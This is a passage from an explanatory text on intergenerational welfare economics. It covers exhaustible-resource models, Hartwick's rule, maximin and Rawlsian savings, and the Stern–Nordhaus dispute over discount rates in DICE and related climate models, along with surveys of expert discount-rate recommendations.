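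A constant risk of extinction restores a best path because it makes ρ in the formula positive. With a yearly risk of 0.1% and η = 1, people on that path use up 0.1% of the remaining stock each year.

### Replacing the resource with capital

Unlike cake, oil can be used to build machines and insulate houses, which later allow people to produce as much with less oil. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, Robert Solow, and Joseph Stiglitz published analyses of such an economy in 1974. *Characterizing the Sustainability Problem in an Exhaustible Resource Model* (Mitra, Asheim and colleagues, 2012) suggests that the same model also describes the atmosphere in the very long run, because the atmosphere can absorb only a limited amount of carbon dioxide without serious climate change.

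Let K be the stock of capital, which does not wear out, and R the amount of the resource that the nation uses each year. Yearly output is

Y = K^a R^b,

where a and b are positive and add up to at most 1. The number of workers is constant and so drops out. One per cent more capital raises output by a per cent, and one per cent more of the resource raises it by b per cent. In a competitive economy, a and b are also the shares of income that go to the owners of capital and of the resource. People consume or invest all output, and total resource use over all time cannot exceed the initial stock S.

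This production function, called Cobb-Douglas, makes the resource indispensable, since output is zero without it. But with enough capital, a tiny amount of the resource can produce as much as people like. Solow defended the choice by considering the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace the resource. If it is above 1, the nation can manage without the resource. If it is below 1, output per unit of the resource has a ceiling, so a finite stock can produce only a finite total, and consumption must dwindle to nothing, as it does with the cake. In the Cobb-Douglas case it is exactly 1, and whether consumption must dwindle depends on a and b.

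Solow showed that a positive level of consumption can last forever if a is greater than b. Suppose that output stays constant and the nation invests a fixed amount every year, so that capital grows linearly. The resource needed to produce the same output is proportional to K^(−a/b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, doubling the capital stock cuts this need to an eighth. Resource use falls so fast that its total over an endless future is finite, and if output is low enough, that total stays within S. If a equals b, doubling capital only halves the need. Yearly use then shrinks roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and because this series has no finite sum, the stock eventually runs out.

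Capital usually earns a much larger share of income than exhaustible resources do, which suggests that a is comfortably above b. This evidence is limited because income shares describe an economy that still uses plenty of the resource, whereas the condition has to hold as use approaches zero. For a broader class of production functions, Dasgupta and Heal found that what counts is the elasticity of substitution when there is very little of the resource per unit of capital, and nobody has observed an industrial economy in that state.

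### Hartwick's rule

To keep consumption constant, the nation must invest all its resource rents in capital such as machines, as the economist John Hartwick showed in 1977. Resource rents are the value of the resource the nation uses up. In this economy, extraction costs nothing and the rents are a share b of output.

The rule follows from a short calculation. Suppose the nation invests a share s of output. Capital grows by sY a year, which is sY/K as a proportion, and this adds a × sY/K to the growth of output. Since aY/K is the return on capital, r, the contribution of new capital is sr. The resource contributes b times the growth rate of its use. To avoid waste, the nation must extract at a pace that makes the resource's marginal product, bY/R, grow at the rate r. If it grew more slowly, people would do better to extract more now and invest the proceeds, and if it grew faster, they should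 leave more in the ground. Resource use therefore grows at the rate of output growth minus r (a negative number). Writing g for output growth,

g = sr + b(g − r), so that g = r(s − b)/(1 − b).

When s equals b, output stays constant, and consumption is a constant share 1 − b of it. Output grows if the nation invests more than its rents and shrinks if it invests less. Hamilton proved that a generalised form of the rule is necessary and sufficient for constant consumption.

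With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 again, and capital starting at three times yearly output, the nation invests 10% of output every year. After 30 years it has twice as much capital and uses an eighth as much of the resource each year. By then three quarters of the original stock is gone, and after a century only 5% is left. The generation living on that last 5% still consumes as much as the first, because it has inherited more than four times as much capital.

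Investing the rents does not make every level of consumption sustainable. The resource needed in total rises with the ninth power of consumption when b = 0.1, so living 10% better for ever would take 2.4 times the stock. If the nation tried it anyway and went on investing exactly its rents, the resource would run out in less than nine years. The highest level that can last is

c = (1 − b) [((a − b)S)^b K_0^(a−b)]^(1/(1−b)),

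where K_0 is the initial capital stock. Mitra and colleagues prove that maximin always has a solution in a much wider class of economies than this one, although in some of them the solution is the trivial one in which the worst-off level is zero.

They also interpret Hartwick's rule to mean that, for a given level of consumption, investing the rents gives the nation as much new capital as possible for each unit of the resource it uses up. Extracting more slowly than the rule implies would leave little output to invest after consumption, while extracting faster would yield less new capital per unit because each extra unit of the resource adds less to output than the one before.

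Earlier work found that when a model moves in yearly steps, as most national accounts do, an efficient path with constant consumption does not exactly follow the usual version of the rule. Asheim and Mitra (2018) redefined the rule by treating the yearly figures as snapshots of a continuous process, and showed that constant consumption then does imply investing the rents.

### Three welfare rules in the same economy

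Maximin recommends the constant path. Discounted utilitarianism leads somewhere quite different, and so does undiscounted utilitarianism.

As in Ramsey's nation, a planner with a positive ρ wants consumption to grow at the rate (r − ρ)/η. If the nation starts with little capital, r is high and people get richer at first. But on any path that keeps consumption from falling, more and more capital works with less and less of the resource, and r tends to zero. Eventually r drops below ρ, and from then on the planner wants consumption to keep falling. Dasgupta and Heal showed that this happens even when a exceeds b, so that the nation could have kept its standard of living for ever.

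The decline can be very slow. With a = 0.3, b = 0.1, ρ = 1% and η = 1.5, the return on capital settles at 0.8% and consumption eventually falls by 0.13% a year, halving about every 520 years. At ρ = 3%, it halves about every 170 years. In both cases, people eventually consume 105% of what they produce, which the model allows because they can consume their capital.

With ρ = 0, the desired growth rate is r/η. This is always positive, so consumption rises without limit, though more and more slowly as r falls. Setting r/η equal to the growth formula above gives the share of output that the planner invests:

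s = b + (1 − b)/η.

The nation invests its resource rents and then saves 1/η of the rest, the same fraction that a nation with no resource to replace would save under Ramsey's rule. As η rises towards infinity, this extra saving falls towards zero and the nation invests only its resource rents, as under Hartwick's rule.

But a best path does not always exist. If η is too low, the planner cares so little about inequality that postponing more consumption always raises the total, as with the cake. A best path requires a to exceed b and η to exceed (1 − b)/(a − b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold for η is 4.5, well above the values that most economists use. If capital includes education and a is 0.6, the threshold drops to 1.8.

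At η = 6, there is a best path, on which the nation invests 25% of output. The first two generations, who are also the poorest, consume less than they would under maximin, and the first consumes only 71% as much. After about fifty years, people are better off than under maximin, and after five centuries they consume 1.7 times as much.

In Ramsey's nation with a constant 5% return, a higher ρ (up to 5%) makes consumption more equal across generations, but in an economy that lives on a finite resource, the same ρ eventually impoverishes later people. *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* uses this contrast to support Koopmans's advice to find out what a welfare rule recommends before adopting it. The advice is sound, but it would not persuade someone who thinks ρ is a matter of impartiality, who could reply that the choice of ρ should not depend on how much of the resource there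 is.

### Objections to maximin

Constant consumption looks fair when the alternative is decline, but much less fair when the nation starts out poor. In Ramsey's economy, where capital is productive and there is no resource to use up, any saving makes the first generation worse off than all the others. With no population growth or technical progress, maximin therefore forbids saving, as HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice* explains. At a 5% return, giving up one unit of consumption once would provide every later generation with an extra 0.05 units a year for ever, but maximin rules this out, as it would even at a 50% return.

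Maximin also keeps a poor nation poor in the resource economy. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, a nation that starts with a tenth of its neighbour's capital and an equal stock of the resource can sustain 60% of the neighbour's consumption. Under maximin it stays at 60% for ever, however small the sacrifice needed to start growing. If every generation before the industrial revolution had applied this rule, people would presumably still live as they did then.

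This happens because the smallest loss to the worst-off generation outweighs any gain to all the others. A high but finite η avoids this result, since the planner will still accept a small loss to poor people if the benefit to richer ones is large enough.

Letting generations overlap can soften the result. The HET Website mentions a model by Edmund Phelps and John Riley in which people save when young and get back part of their savings when old. Some saving can then be compatible with maximin, but only to the extent that savers live to be repaid.

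John Rawls, the philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) made maximin famous, saw the difficulty and did not apply the rule to saving in this way. He thought saving needed its own principle because later generations cannot repay earlier ones.

Rawls bases his just savings principle on what people would agree to if they had to set a schedule of saving rates without knowing which generation they belonged to. He supposes that they care about their descendants, and that each will ask of their own generation only what they would want earlier generations to have done. They have to weigh what they could reasonably expect from their parents against what they would be willing to do for their children. Under such a schedule, poor generations save little and richer ones save more, but once a society has secure and just institutions, it need only preserve what it has. In an economy that uses up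 a finite resource, that would presumably mean following something like Hartwick's rule.

Rawls's principle lets a poor society grow without taking from its poorest members the two thirds of income that Ramsey's rule can require. But Rawls gives no way to calculate the saving rate. Two people who accept his principle could defend rates of 5% and 25%, and it is hard to see how either could show that the other was wrong. The principle also relies heavily on the assumption that people care about their descendants, since the first generation inherits no savings and would otherwise have no reason to agree to it.

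### Technical progress

All of these results assume that technology stands still. Even slow progress changes them a great deal.

Suppose that people in the cake economy learn to get more out of each unit, so that its usefulness grows at a rate γ. A unit left uneaten now earns a return of γ, and a planner who discounts wants consumption to grow at the rate (γ − ρ)/η, which is positive if γ exceeds ρ and negative if γ is smaller. A planner with ρ = 0 now has a best path whenever η exceeds 1, with consumption growing at γ/η. Maximin now gives a definite path too, with consumption constant at γS. At γ = 1%, the first generation uses 1% of the stock in its first year, and later generations use ever smaller amounts. No generation is richer than the one before, because early generations use more of the resource in the expectation that later ones will know how to get more out of each unit.

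Suppose that capital can replace the resource and that output for given K and R also grows by γ a year. The nation can then hold its capital constant, cut resource use by γ/b a year and still produce the same output. Total resource use over all time is finite for any positive γ, so constant consumption is possible even if a is less than b. If the nation keeps investing exactly its resource rents, consumption grows at γ/(1 − b), so it could invest less without leaving later generations worse off than the present one.

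Discounting no longer has to end in poverty either. In the long run, consumption under discounted utilitarianism grows at the rate

g = (γ − bρ)/(1 − a − b + ηb),

which is positive if γ exceeds b times ρ. With b = 0.1 and ρ = 1%, progress of slightly more than 0.1% a year is enough. At γ = 0.5%, a = 0.3 and η = 1.5, consumption grows at about 0.5% a year, where without progress it would shrink by 0.13%.

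So the gloomy result for discounted utilitarianism assumes almost no technical progress, which few economists expect in the near future. But the optimistic result also needs a demanding assumption, that progress continues forever at a steady rate. With capital held constant, γ = 0.5% and b = 0.1, the nation cuts its use of the resource by 5% a year. After a century it produces the same output with 0.7% of the original amount, and after two centuries with less than 0.005%. This may be possible for energy from oil, since sunlight can replace it. It is much harder to believe for a resource such as phosphorus, which every crop needs.

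## The dispute between Stern and Nordhaus over climate policy

Climate change combines features of Ramsey's nation and an economy that lives on a finite resource. The atmosphere can hold only so much carbon dioxide before the climate changes seriously, but new capital and technology will probably still make later generations richer. How much people should pay today to limit warming depends on how a planner weighs losses to those richer generations.

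In October 2006 the British government published the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change by a team led by the economist Nicholas Stern. It called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions. Within weeks, Nordhaus replied that this conclusion depended on Stern's choice of discount rate. Both economists judged policies by discounted utilitarianism, and they disagreed mostly because they used different values for ρ, η and growth.

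### How DICE works

Nordhaus has revised DICE many times since he first built it in 1992. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, sets out the equations of DICE-2016, which moves in five-year steps. Before any climate damage, the world produces

Y = A K^α L^(1−α),

where K is capital, L is population and A is the level of technology. The planner cannot change the paths of A and L, so most economic growth in DICE would happen under any climate policy.

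Production emits σ(1 − μ)Y of carbon dioxide a year, where Y is output, σ is emissions per unit of output, and μ is the share of these emissions the planner chooses to prevent. Changes in land use add a little more. σ falls over time as technology improves. The emitted carbon spreads among the atmosphere, the upper ocean and the deep ocean. Its heating effect depends on the logarithm of its concentration in the air, so every doubling adds the same amount of heating. The ocean absorbs some of the heat, which delays the warming.

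Warming of T degrees Celsius above the pre-industrial temperature causes damage equal to about 0.24 × T² per cent of output, or roughly 2% at 3°C and 8% at 6°C. Cutting emissions by a fraction μ takes a share of output proportional to μ^2.6, so doubling the cut costs about six times as much. Clean technologies get cheaper over time, which is a reason to postpone some cuts even without discounting. People consume or invest the output that remains after damage and abatement. The planner chooses consumption and μ in every period to maximise the discounted sum of utility.

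Suppose someone emits one extra tonne of carbon dioxide today. Every later period is then slightly warmer and produces slightly less. The social cost of carbon is the value today of all the damage from that tonne, calculated by multiplying each loss by the combined weight at its date and adding up the results. The planner raises μ until the cost of preventing one more tonne equals the social cost of carbon. A carbon tax at the same level would lead firms to make the same cuts. Because the cost of preventing the last tonne rises with μ^1.6, a tax three times as high makes the cut twice as large.

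The results also depend on technical choices unrelated to ethics. According to Cai, the ten-year time steps in earlier versions of DICE made the optimal tax up to 50% higher than yearly steps would have. A later comparison with detailed climate models found that the climate equations in DICE-2016 were badly calibrated.

### Where the two sides differed

The Stern Review estimated that unchecked climate change would be as bad as losing at least 5%, and perhaps 20%, of world consumption every year forever. It estimated that avoiding the worst of the damage would cost about 1% of world output a year. *The worth of an ice-sheet* (Baer, 2007) gives the Review's target as a concentration of greenhouse gases equivalent to 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide or lower.

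The Stern Review set ρ at 0.1% and η at 1. With growth of 1.3% a year, this makes the consumption discount rate 1.4%. Nordhaus used a ρ of 1.5% and an η of 2 in DICE-2007, which gives 5.5% if consumption grows at 2%. (Greaves lists a ρ of 1% and a rate of 5% for Nordhaus's 2008 book.) Nordhaus recommended a "climate-policy ramp", with modest emissions cuts at first and much larger ones later.

In the abstract of *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), Nordhaus concludes that Stern's recommendations "depend decisively" on a discount rate near zero. In the 2007 version, he tested this by putting Stern's ρ and η into DICE. The optimal carbon price for 2015 rose from about $35 to about $360 per ton of carbon (roughly $10 to $98 per ton of carbon dioxide). Nothing else in the model changed, so differences over climate science or the cost of clean energy could not explain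 the increase.

The table shows how each set of values weighs one unit of consumption a century from now.

| Values | ρ | η | Growth | Discount factor | Marginal utility | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Stern Review with faster growth | 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 0.90 | 0.135 | 0.12 |
| DICE-2007 | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 0.22 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
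| DICE-2016 | 1.5% | 1.45 | 2% | 0.22 | 0.055 | 0.012 |

If consumption grows at 2% a year in both cases, Stern gives consumption a century from now ten times the weight that Nordhaus's DICE-2016 model gives it. The difference in the rate of pure time preference (ρ) contributes a factor of about four, and the difference in the elasticity of marginal utility (η) contributes a factor of about two and a half. At the time of the dispute, the gap was sixtyfold, and most of it came from diminishing marginal utility. The difference in ρ again contributed a factor of four, but Nordhaus's η of 2 contributed a factor of more than seven, and his higher growth forecast doubled the gap.

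Damage in DICE is a share of output, so the weight on a proportional loss also matters. At 2% annual growth, losing 1% of consumption a hundred years from now is as bad as losing 0.9% today under Stern's values, and 0.09% today under those of DICE-2016.

Nordhaus also ran DICE with Stern's ρ of 0.1% but an η of 3, and the optimal carbon price fell back almost to his own figure. A planner can therefore weight all generations' utility almost equally and still recommend a gradual policy if later people are much richer.

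### Ethical reasoning and market returns

Stern chose ρ on ethical grounds. He held that a person's well-being matters equally whenever they live, and he discounted it only for the chance that humanity might not survive. Greaves reports a further argument from the economist Tyler Cowen. If Sarah could live in this century or the next, and would be slightly better off in the next, it seems better that she live later, provided it makes no difference to anyone else. A planner with a ρ of 1.5% would disagree unless living a century later made her well-being about four and a half times as high.

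Nordhaus thought economists should observe the discount rate instead of deriving it from ethics. He identified it with the real return on capital and cited figures around 6%. Even a return of only 4%, he argued, would require ρ to be 2.7% or η to be 3 if growth were 1.3%, as Stern assumed. He accused Stern of "Government House utilitarianism", meaning that a small elite was imposing its values on everyone else. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, similarly complained of paternalism, because people's everyday saving seems to show that they discount future utility.

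A more practical objection to a low discount rate is that it could make poor investments look good. A dollar that earns 6% a year grows to about $340 in a century, while a dollar spent on a climate project that barely passes a cost-benefit test at 1.4% returns about $4. If a government could invest the dollar and leave it untouched for a hundred years, the people of the next century would prefer the investment, but no government can stop its successors from spending the money early. The difference in returns is a good reason to look for better projects first, but not a reason to consume the dollar.

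A deeper problem with relying on market returns is that people who save for retirement are comparing their own consumption at two dates, which is little guide to how much they should sacrifice for strangers. People who are not yet born cannot lend or borrow. Market returns also omit the harm that production does to others, including through climate change. Market rates also differ with risk. Shares have historically returned several percentage points more than safe government bonds, so an economist who wants to follow the market must still decide how risky climate policy is.

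Even agreement on a single rate would not determine ρ and η separately. If growth is 1.3%, a ρ of 2.7% with an η of 1 gives a rate of 4%, and so does a ρ of 0.1% with an η of 3. As in Ramsey's nation, the two pairs would give very different rates if consumption fell, and market data from a growing economy cannot show which pair is right for a shrinking one.

The appeal to democracy depends on what a government is for. Greaves contrasts the economist Stephen Marglin, who thought a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of living citizens, with Arthur Pigou, who thought it was also a trustee for the unborn. If Pigou was right, voters' impatience does not settle the matter. Even on Marglin's view, Stern was entitled to try to change voters' minds by publishing a report.

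Weitzman took a position between Stern's and Nordhaus's. He was sceptical of Stern's low rate but thought economists were much less sure of the right rate for climate change than they tended to assume. He had argued in 1998 that a planner who is unsure of the rate should average the discount factors rather than the rates. If 1.4% and 5.5% are equally likely, the average discount factor after a century is 0.125, which corresponds to a constant rate of 2.1%. After two centuries the corresponding rate is 1.75%, because the discount factor at 5.5% is by then negligible. Christian Gollier showed that averaging future values instead of present values gives a rate that rises with time. Most economists who have since studied this conflict agree with something like Weitzman's result, though not on the reasons for it.

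Stern (2013) continues to defend the Review's approach in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, arguing that critics often misapply standard discounting because they pay too little attention to the size of the potential damage and overlook the problems with market information. If warming could stop or reverse growth, g depends on the policy under discussion, and anyone who uses a rate based on steady growth is assuming that the worst will not happen. This is a fair criticism of a fixed rate of 5.5%. It applies less to DICE itself, which recalculates consumption for each policy, although the damages in DICE are mild enough that growth continues regardless.

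### A small loss that never ends

Nordhaus tried to show that Stern's values have absurd consequences. He imagined scientists discovering a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will reduce consumption by 0.1% forever, starting in 2200. On Stern's values, people today should be willing to give up 56% of one year's world consumption, about $30 trillion, to remove it. If consumption per person grows at 1.3% a year, the first people to benefit will be about twelve times as rich as the people who pay.

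The figure follows from logarithmic utility. When η is 1, losing 0.1% of consumption costs everyone about 0.001 units of utility, however rich they are. From 2007, the loss is 193 years away, and its discounted sum is

0.001 × e^(−0.001 × 193) / 0.001 = 0.82.

Giving up a share x of this year's consumption lowers utility by −ln(1 − x), which equals 0.82 when x is 0.56. With DICE-2016's parameter values and the same growth, the planner would give up only about 0.09% of a year's consumption, or about $45 billion.

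The justified payment in the example is high largely because the loss never ends. Under Stern's values, half of the total loss occurs after about 2890. If the wrinkle disappeared in 2300, the justified payment would fall from 56% to 7.5%. A defender of low discounting can therefore say that the loss looks tiny only because people struggle to add up small harms over many centuries. With a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, humanity can expect to suffer the loss for more than 800 years, and 800 losses of 0.1% add up to 80% of a year's consumption.

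This explains the arithmetic but may not persuade anyone who thinks people twelve times as rich should bear the loss themselves. Anyone who thinks so is objecting to an η of 1, which makes equal percentage losses equally bad for rich and poor. With an η of 2 and the same ρ of 0.1%, the justified payment falls to about 0.5% of a year's consumption.

The higher η weakens the case that Stern's supporters make for rapid emissions cuts. At 2% growth, if ρ is 0.1% and η is 2, a unit of consumption in a century has a weight of 0.017, not far above the 0.012 in DICE-2016. Stern's supporters can keep ρ near zero, but they need some other reason for rapid cuts, such as severe damage or damage that falls on poor people.

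Defenders of low discounting can also appeal to Scheffler's view that people need not always do what is impartially best. On this view, the wrinkle could be as bad as Stern's values imply, and people today could still be permitted to refuse to give up half a year's consumption to remove it. But this reply also weakens the Review's case, because the Review recommended a policy by comparing sums of discounted utility.

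### The three roles of η

In the consumption discount rate, η measures aversion to inequality between generations. It also measures aversion to risk and to inequality among people alive at the same time, because all three depend on how quickly marginal utility falls.

An equal chance of consuming $50 or $150 averages $100, but a planner with an η of 1 would value it the same as a certain $87, and one with an η of 2 the same as a certain $75. With a higher η, marginal utility falls more quickly, so the possible gain makes up for less of the possible loss.

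People's attitudes in the three cases may differ. Greaves describes a questionnaire in which people made choices on behalf of imaginary grandchildren. Their answers implied a median η between 2 and 3 for risk and about 2 for inequality. If the British government wanted every taxpayer to give up the same amount of utility, its income tax implied an η of 1.97 in the early 1970s and 1.3 to 1.4 in the late 1990s. These figures describe what people and governments do, and a planner would still need an argument for adopting them.

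Because η serves all three purposes, its effect on climate policy is hard to predict. Suppose a payer today consumes 1, while an average person in a century will consume 7.4. Raising η from 1 to 2 cuts the future average person's marginal utility from 0.135 to 0.018. But if some victims of climate change will consume only 0.5, the same change raises their marginal utility from 2 to 4. If more than about 5.5% of the monetary damage falls on these poor people, the higher η gives the total damage more weight. This calculation leaves out ρ, which reduces both groups' weights by the same proportion.

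A higher η can also give more weight to futures in which climate change makes everyone poor. To study risk separately, economists use Epstein-Zin preferences, a more general welfare formula with one parameter for aversion to risk and another for aversion to inequality over time. Cai reviews results from DSICE, a version of DICE-2007 with uncertain growth and climate tipping points, which are irreversible changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet. When tipping points are the only risk, greater aversion to inequality over time always lowers the social cost of carbon, while greater aversion to risk always raises it because cutting emissions works like insurance.

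When growth is uncertain, greater aversion to risk lowers the social cost of carbon if aversion to inequality over time is weak, and raises it if that aversion is strong. A formula that forces the two attitudes to be equal would poorly serve a planner who wants to guard against disaster but cares little about inequality between generations. The social cost of carbon also depends on the size of the risks. In a version of DSICE with five interacting tipping points, its initial value was nearly eight times as high as without them.

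### Rich and poor in the same generation

In DICE, everyone alive at the same time is equally rich. Budolfson, Dennig and colleagues relaxed this assumption with a model called NICE in *The comparative importance for optimal climate policy of discounting, inequalities and catastrophes* (2017). NICE builds on RICE, Nordhaus's regional version of DICE, and divides the population of each of its twelve regions into five income groups.

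They illustrate the importance of distribution with a region in which half the people consume $4,000 a year and half consume $40,000. Climate damage of 5% of total consumption costs a pair of people, one from each group, $2,200. If losses are proportional to consumption, the poor person loses $200 and the rich person $2,000. If they are inversely proportional, the poor person loses $2,000, half their consumption, and the rich person $200. With an η of 2, the same monetary damage reduces total utility by about 17 times as much in the second case as in the first.

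With a ρ of 2%, raising η lowered the optimal carbon price in NICE when damage was proportional to income. Raising η increased the price when damage was inversely proportional to income, or when rich people paid most of the cost of abatement. The economist Thomas Schelling had suspected in 1995 that inequality might reverse the usual effect of η. The reversal disappeared at a ρ of zero, because the planner was already preventing most of the damage and a higher η mainly protected poor people today from the cost of abatement. At a ρ of 1%, η made little difference.

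With Nordhaus's ρ and η and damage inversely proportional to income, optimal abatement in NICE is about as high as in RICE with Stern's values. Budolfson and colleagues found that the distribution of damage mattered more than adding a catastrophe that would destroy half of world output at 4°C or 6°C. When damage falls on the poor, the planner already keeps temperatures well below the catastrophe's threshold. Nobody knows how damage will be distributed. Many studies project that the poor will lose a larger share of their income than the rich, but exact inverse proportionality is an extreme assumption.

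RICE uses Negishi weights, which give the utility of people in rich regions more weight than that of people in poor regions. These weights exactly cancel differences in marginal utility between regions. At an η of 1.5, someone who consumes ten times as much as another person gets about 32 times the weight, so a dollar counts the same for both. Modellers adopted the weights partly because a planner who counted everyone equally would want to transfer huge sums from rich to poor countries, which seemed politically unrealistic. This treatment is inconsistent, because the model gives a dollar less value when it goes to richer people in the future, but not when it goes to richer people today.

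*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2026) replaces the Negishi weights in RICE with equal weights and adds an explicit constraint against transfers. If all regions must have the same carbon price, equal weights raise the price for 2025 by about 15%. If prices may differ, rich regions pay more and poor regions less, and total emissions over time are 21% lower than with Negishi weights.

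In theory, equal weights could have lowered the price instead, because a uniform carbon price hurts poor regions more. The price rose largely because of Africa, which has the highest marginal damage in the model and the fastest population growth. The best carbon price for Africa is more than twice the best price for the United States, but Negishi weights held the price down by giving African utility the least weight. The 15% increase is still small compared with the tenfold effect of Stern's ρ and η in DICE. Dividing regions into income groups made more difference in NICE, probably because regional averages hide the losses of the poorest people.

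Inequality may also change over time. van der Ploeg, Emmerling and Groom (2023), in *The social cost of carbon with intragenerational inequality and economic uncertainty*, separate all three kinds of aversion. Leaving risk aside, their consumption discount rate is

ρ + η_b (g − η_w h).

Here η_b measures aversion to inequality between generations, and η_w measures aversion to inequality within them. h is the amount by which average consumption grows faster than the median person's consumption. If inequality increases, h is positive and the discount rate falls, because growth in average consumption overstates how much better off later generations will be.

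Van der Ploeg and colleagues use parameters that match observed interest rates and risk premiums. They estimate the social cost of carbon for 2020 at $125 per ton of carbon dioxide if they ignore inequality within generations, $81 if inequality continues to fall, and $213 if it rises. Even a planner who follows market rates therefore needs to forecast inequality, because plausible forecasts change the estimate by a factor of more than two.

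### Discounting in DICE-2023

Lint Barrage and Nordhaus published DICE-2023, the latest major version, in 2024. They reduced ρ to 0.1%, the figure in the Stern Review, and η to 0.95. These values would give a consumption discount rate of only 2% when consumption grows at 2%, but they also added 2.5 percentage points for risk.

Barrage and Nordhaus reasoned that damage is roughly proportional to output, so cutting emissions brings the largest benefits in futures where the world is rich and needs them least. Investors demand a higher return from assets that pay most when the economy does well. Barrage and Nordhaus assumed that climate investments carry half the risk of ordinary capital, so they added half of a 5% risk premium to the discount rate. This would be wrong if the worst damage came in futures where growth had failed, because cutting emissions would then act as insurance.

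With the premium, the discount rate at 2% growth is about 4.5%, almost the same as the 4.4% implied by DICE-2016. A unit of consumption a century from now has a weight of 0.011, compared with 0.012 in DICE-2016. But the weight now depends less on growth. If consumption stopped growing, the rate would be 2.6% in DICE-2023 but only 1.5% with the DICE-2016 values, so consumption a century from now would get about a third of the weight it had in DICE-2016.

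The optimal policy nevertheless became stricter. Warming in 2100 on the optimal path fell from about 3.5°C in DICE-2016 to below 3°C, and the optimal carbon price for 2020 rose to about $50 per ton of carbon dioxide. The new values of ρ and η and the risk premium can explain little of this, since they leave the discount rate about the same or slightly higher at a given growth rate. Barrage and Nordhaus also raised the estimated damage from 3°C of warming from about 2% to 3% of output and updated the cost of abatement. They also replaced the old climate equations, as Cai notes.

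Discounting still has a large effect on the carbon price in the new model. When Barrage and Nordhaus fixed the consumption discount rate at 5%, the social cost of carbon for 2020 was about $32 per ton of carbon dioxide, and at 2% it was about $176.

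## The rates that experts recommend and governments use

The dispute between Stern and Nordhaus did not show which of them was closer to the typical view among economists who had written about discounting. For *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals since 2000. They sent out the survey in 2014 and asked for values that would suit public projects lasting more than a hundred years. Of the economists surveyed, 185 gave figures and another 12 sent only comments.

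The survey asked for a rate to apply to certainty-equivalent benefits, which are the guaranteed sums that would be worth as much as the uncertain benefits. The rate therefore leaves out any premium for the risk of a particular project.

| Question | Median | Mean | Most common answer | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0 | 0 to 8% |
| η | 1 | 1.35 | 1 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth of consumption per person | 1.6% | 1.7% | 2% | −2% to 5% |
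| Risk-free interest rate, after inflation | 2% | 2.4% | 2% | 0 to 6% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.3% | 2% | 0 to 10% |

Thirty percent of the economists recommended a rate at or below Stern's 1.4%, and only 9% recommended one at or above the 4.5% that Drupp and colleagues attributed to Nordhaus. When asked which rates they would be comfortable recommending, 77% gave a range that included 2%, and 92% gave a range that overlapped the interval from 1% to 3%. But two economists at opposite ends of that interval would disagree by a factor of seven about how much to pay for a benefit a century from now, because a unit of consumption then has a weight of 0.37 at 1% and 0.05 at 3%.

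Most of the economists did not get their rate from ρ + ηg. Only 36 recommended the rate that their own values of ρ, η and g implied. The median of those implied rates was 3%, a full point above the median recommendation. (Putting the three median answers into the formula gives only 2.1%. But neither ρ nor η can fall below zero, while many economists chose a high value for one or the other, and either is enough to raise the result.)

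Uncertain growth is one reason to recommend less than the formula implies. Marginal utility rises more when consumption turns out lower than expected than it falls when consumption turns out higher by the same amount, so uncertainty makes provision for the future more valuable. If growth varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of σ, the rate becomes

ρ + ηg − ½η(η + 1)σ².

With η = 1 and σ = 3.6%, a standard estimate, the deduction is only 0.13 percentage points. σ would have to average 11% to explain why some economists recommended less than their own formula implied, so many of them must have had other reasons. Those who mentioned the growing scarcity of nature, for example, recommended about one percentage point less than those who did not. Other economists recommended more than the formula implied, often because a government could earn a higher return by investing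 elsewhere.

### Why philosophers also accept 2%

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, gave the same questionnaire to 46 philosophers who had written about discounting. Of the 29 who replied, only 15 gave figures, and some questions had as few as 10 answers. The philosophers' median rate was 2.4%, and their mean of 2.27% was the same as the economists'. All but one of those who gave a range would accept 2%. Nesje and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' recommended rates, but with so few philosophers, the test could have detected only a large difference.

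The philosophers' median ρ was zero and their median η was 1.3, compared with 0.5% and 1 for the economists. If consumption grows at 1.6% a year, both pairs of values give a discount rate of 2.1%. The philosophers' lower ρ offsets their higher η only while the economy grows. If consumption fell by 1% a year, a unit of consumption a century from now would have a weight of 3.7 under the philosophers' values and 1.6 under the economists'.

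In their comments, the economists mostly suggested refinements to discounted utilitarianism, such as a better treatment of uncertainty or of environmental goods that money cannot replace. Philosophers were more likely to question whether adding up utility is the right approach, and several appealed to rights and duties. One philosopher would set η at 0 for wrongful harm to future generations, such as climate change, and at 1.5 for everything else. On this view, a victim's wealth does not reduce their claim, just as it does not excuse a thief. Another philosopher thought people could give more weight to those near and dear to them, which would justify a positive ρ that declines to zero within a few generations.

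The philosophers were also less hostile to market rates than their comments suggest. Half of them recommended a discount rate equal to their own forecast of the risk-free interest rate, compared with 27% of the economists. Nesje and colleagues asked both groups how much weight governments should put on justice towards future generations and how much on expected financial returns. On average, the philosophers gave justice 79% of the weight and the economists gave it 62%.

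### The surveyed values in DICE

Nesje and colleagues put the two groups' median values of ρ and η into an updated version of DICE-2016 to see what they imply for climate policy. Among the philosophers who gave both parameters, the median was 0.075% for ρ and 1.25 for η. At 2% growth, these values give a discount rate of 2.6%, almost the same as the economists' 2.5%. Optimal warming by 2100 was therefore about 1.4°C for both groups, and the social cost of carbon in 2020 was just over $200 per ton of carbon dioxide.

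Optimal warming was about 3.5°C in Nordhaus's version of DICE-2016. Discounting explains only part of the difference, because the economists who updated the model also replaced its carbon and temperature equations and revised its damage estimates. They ran the updated model with the values of ρ and η from each respondent to the 2014 survey. Meeting the 2°C target was optimal under about three quarters of these pairs of values, and meeting the 1.5°C target was optimal under about a third.

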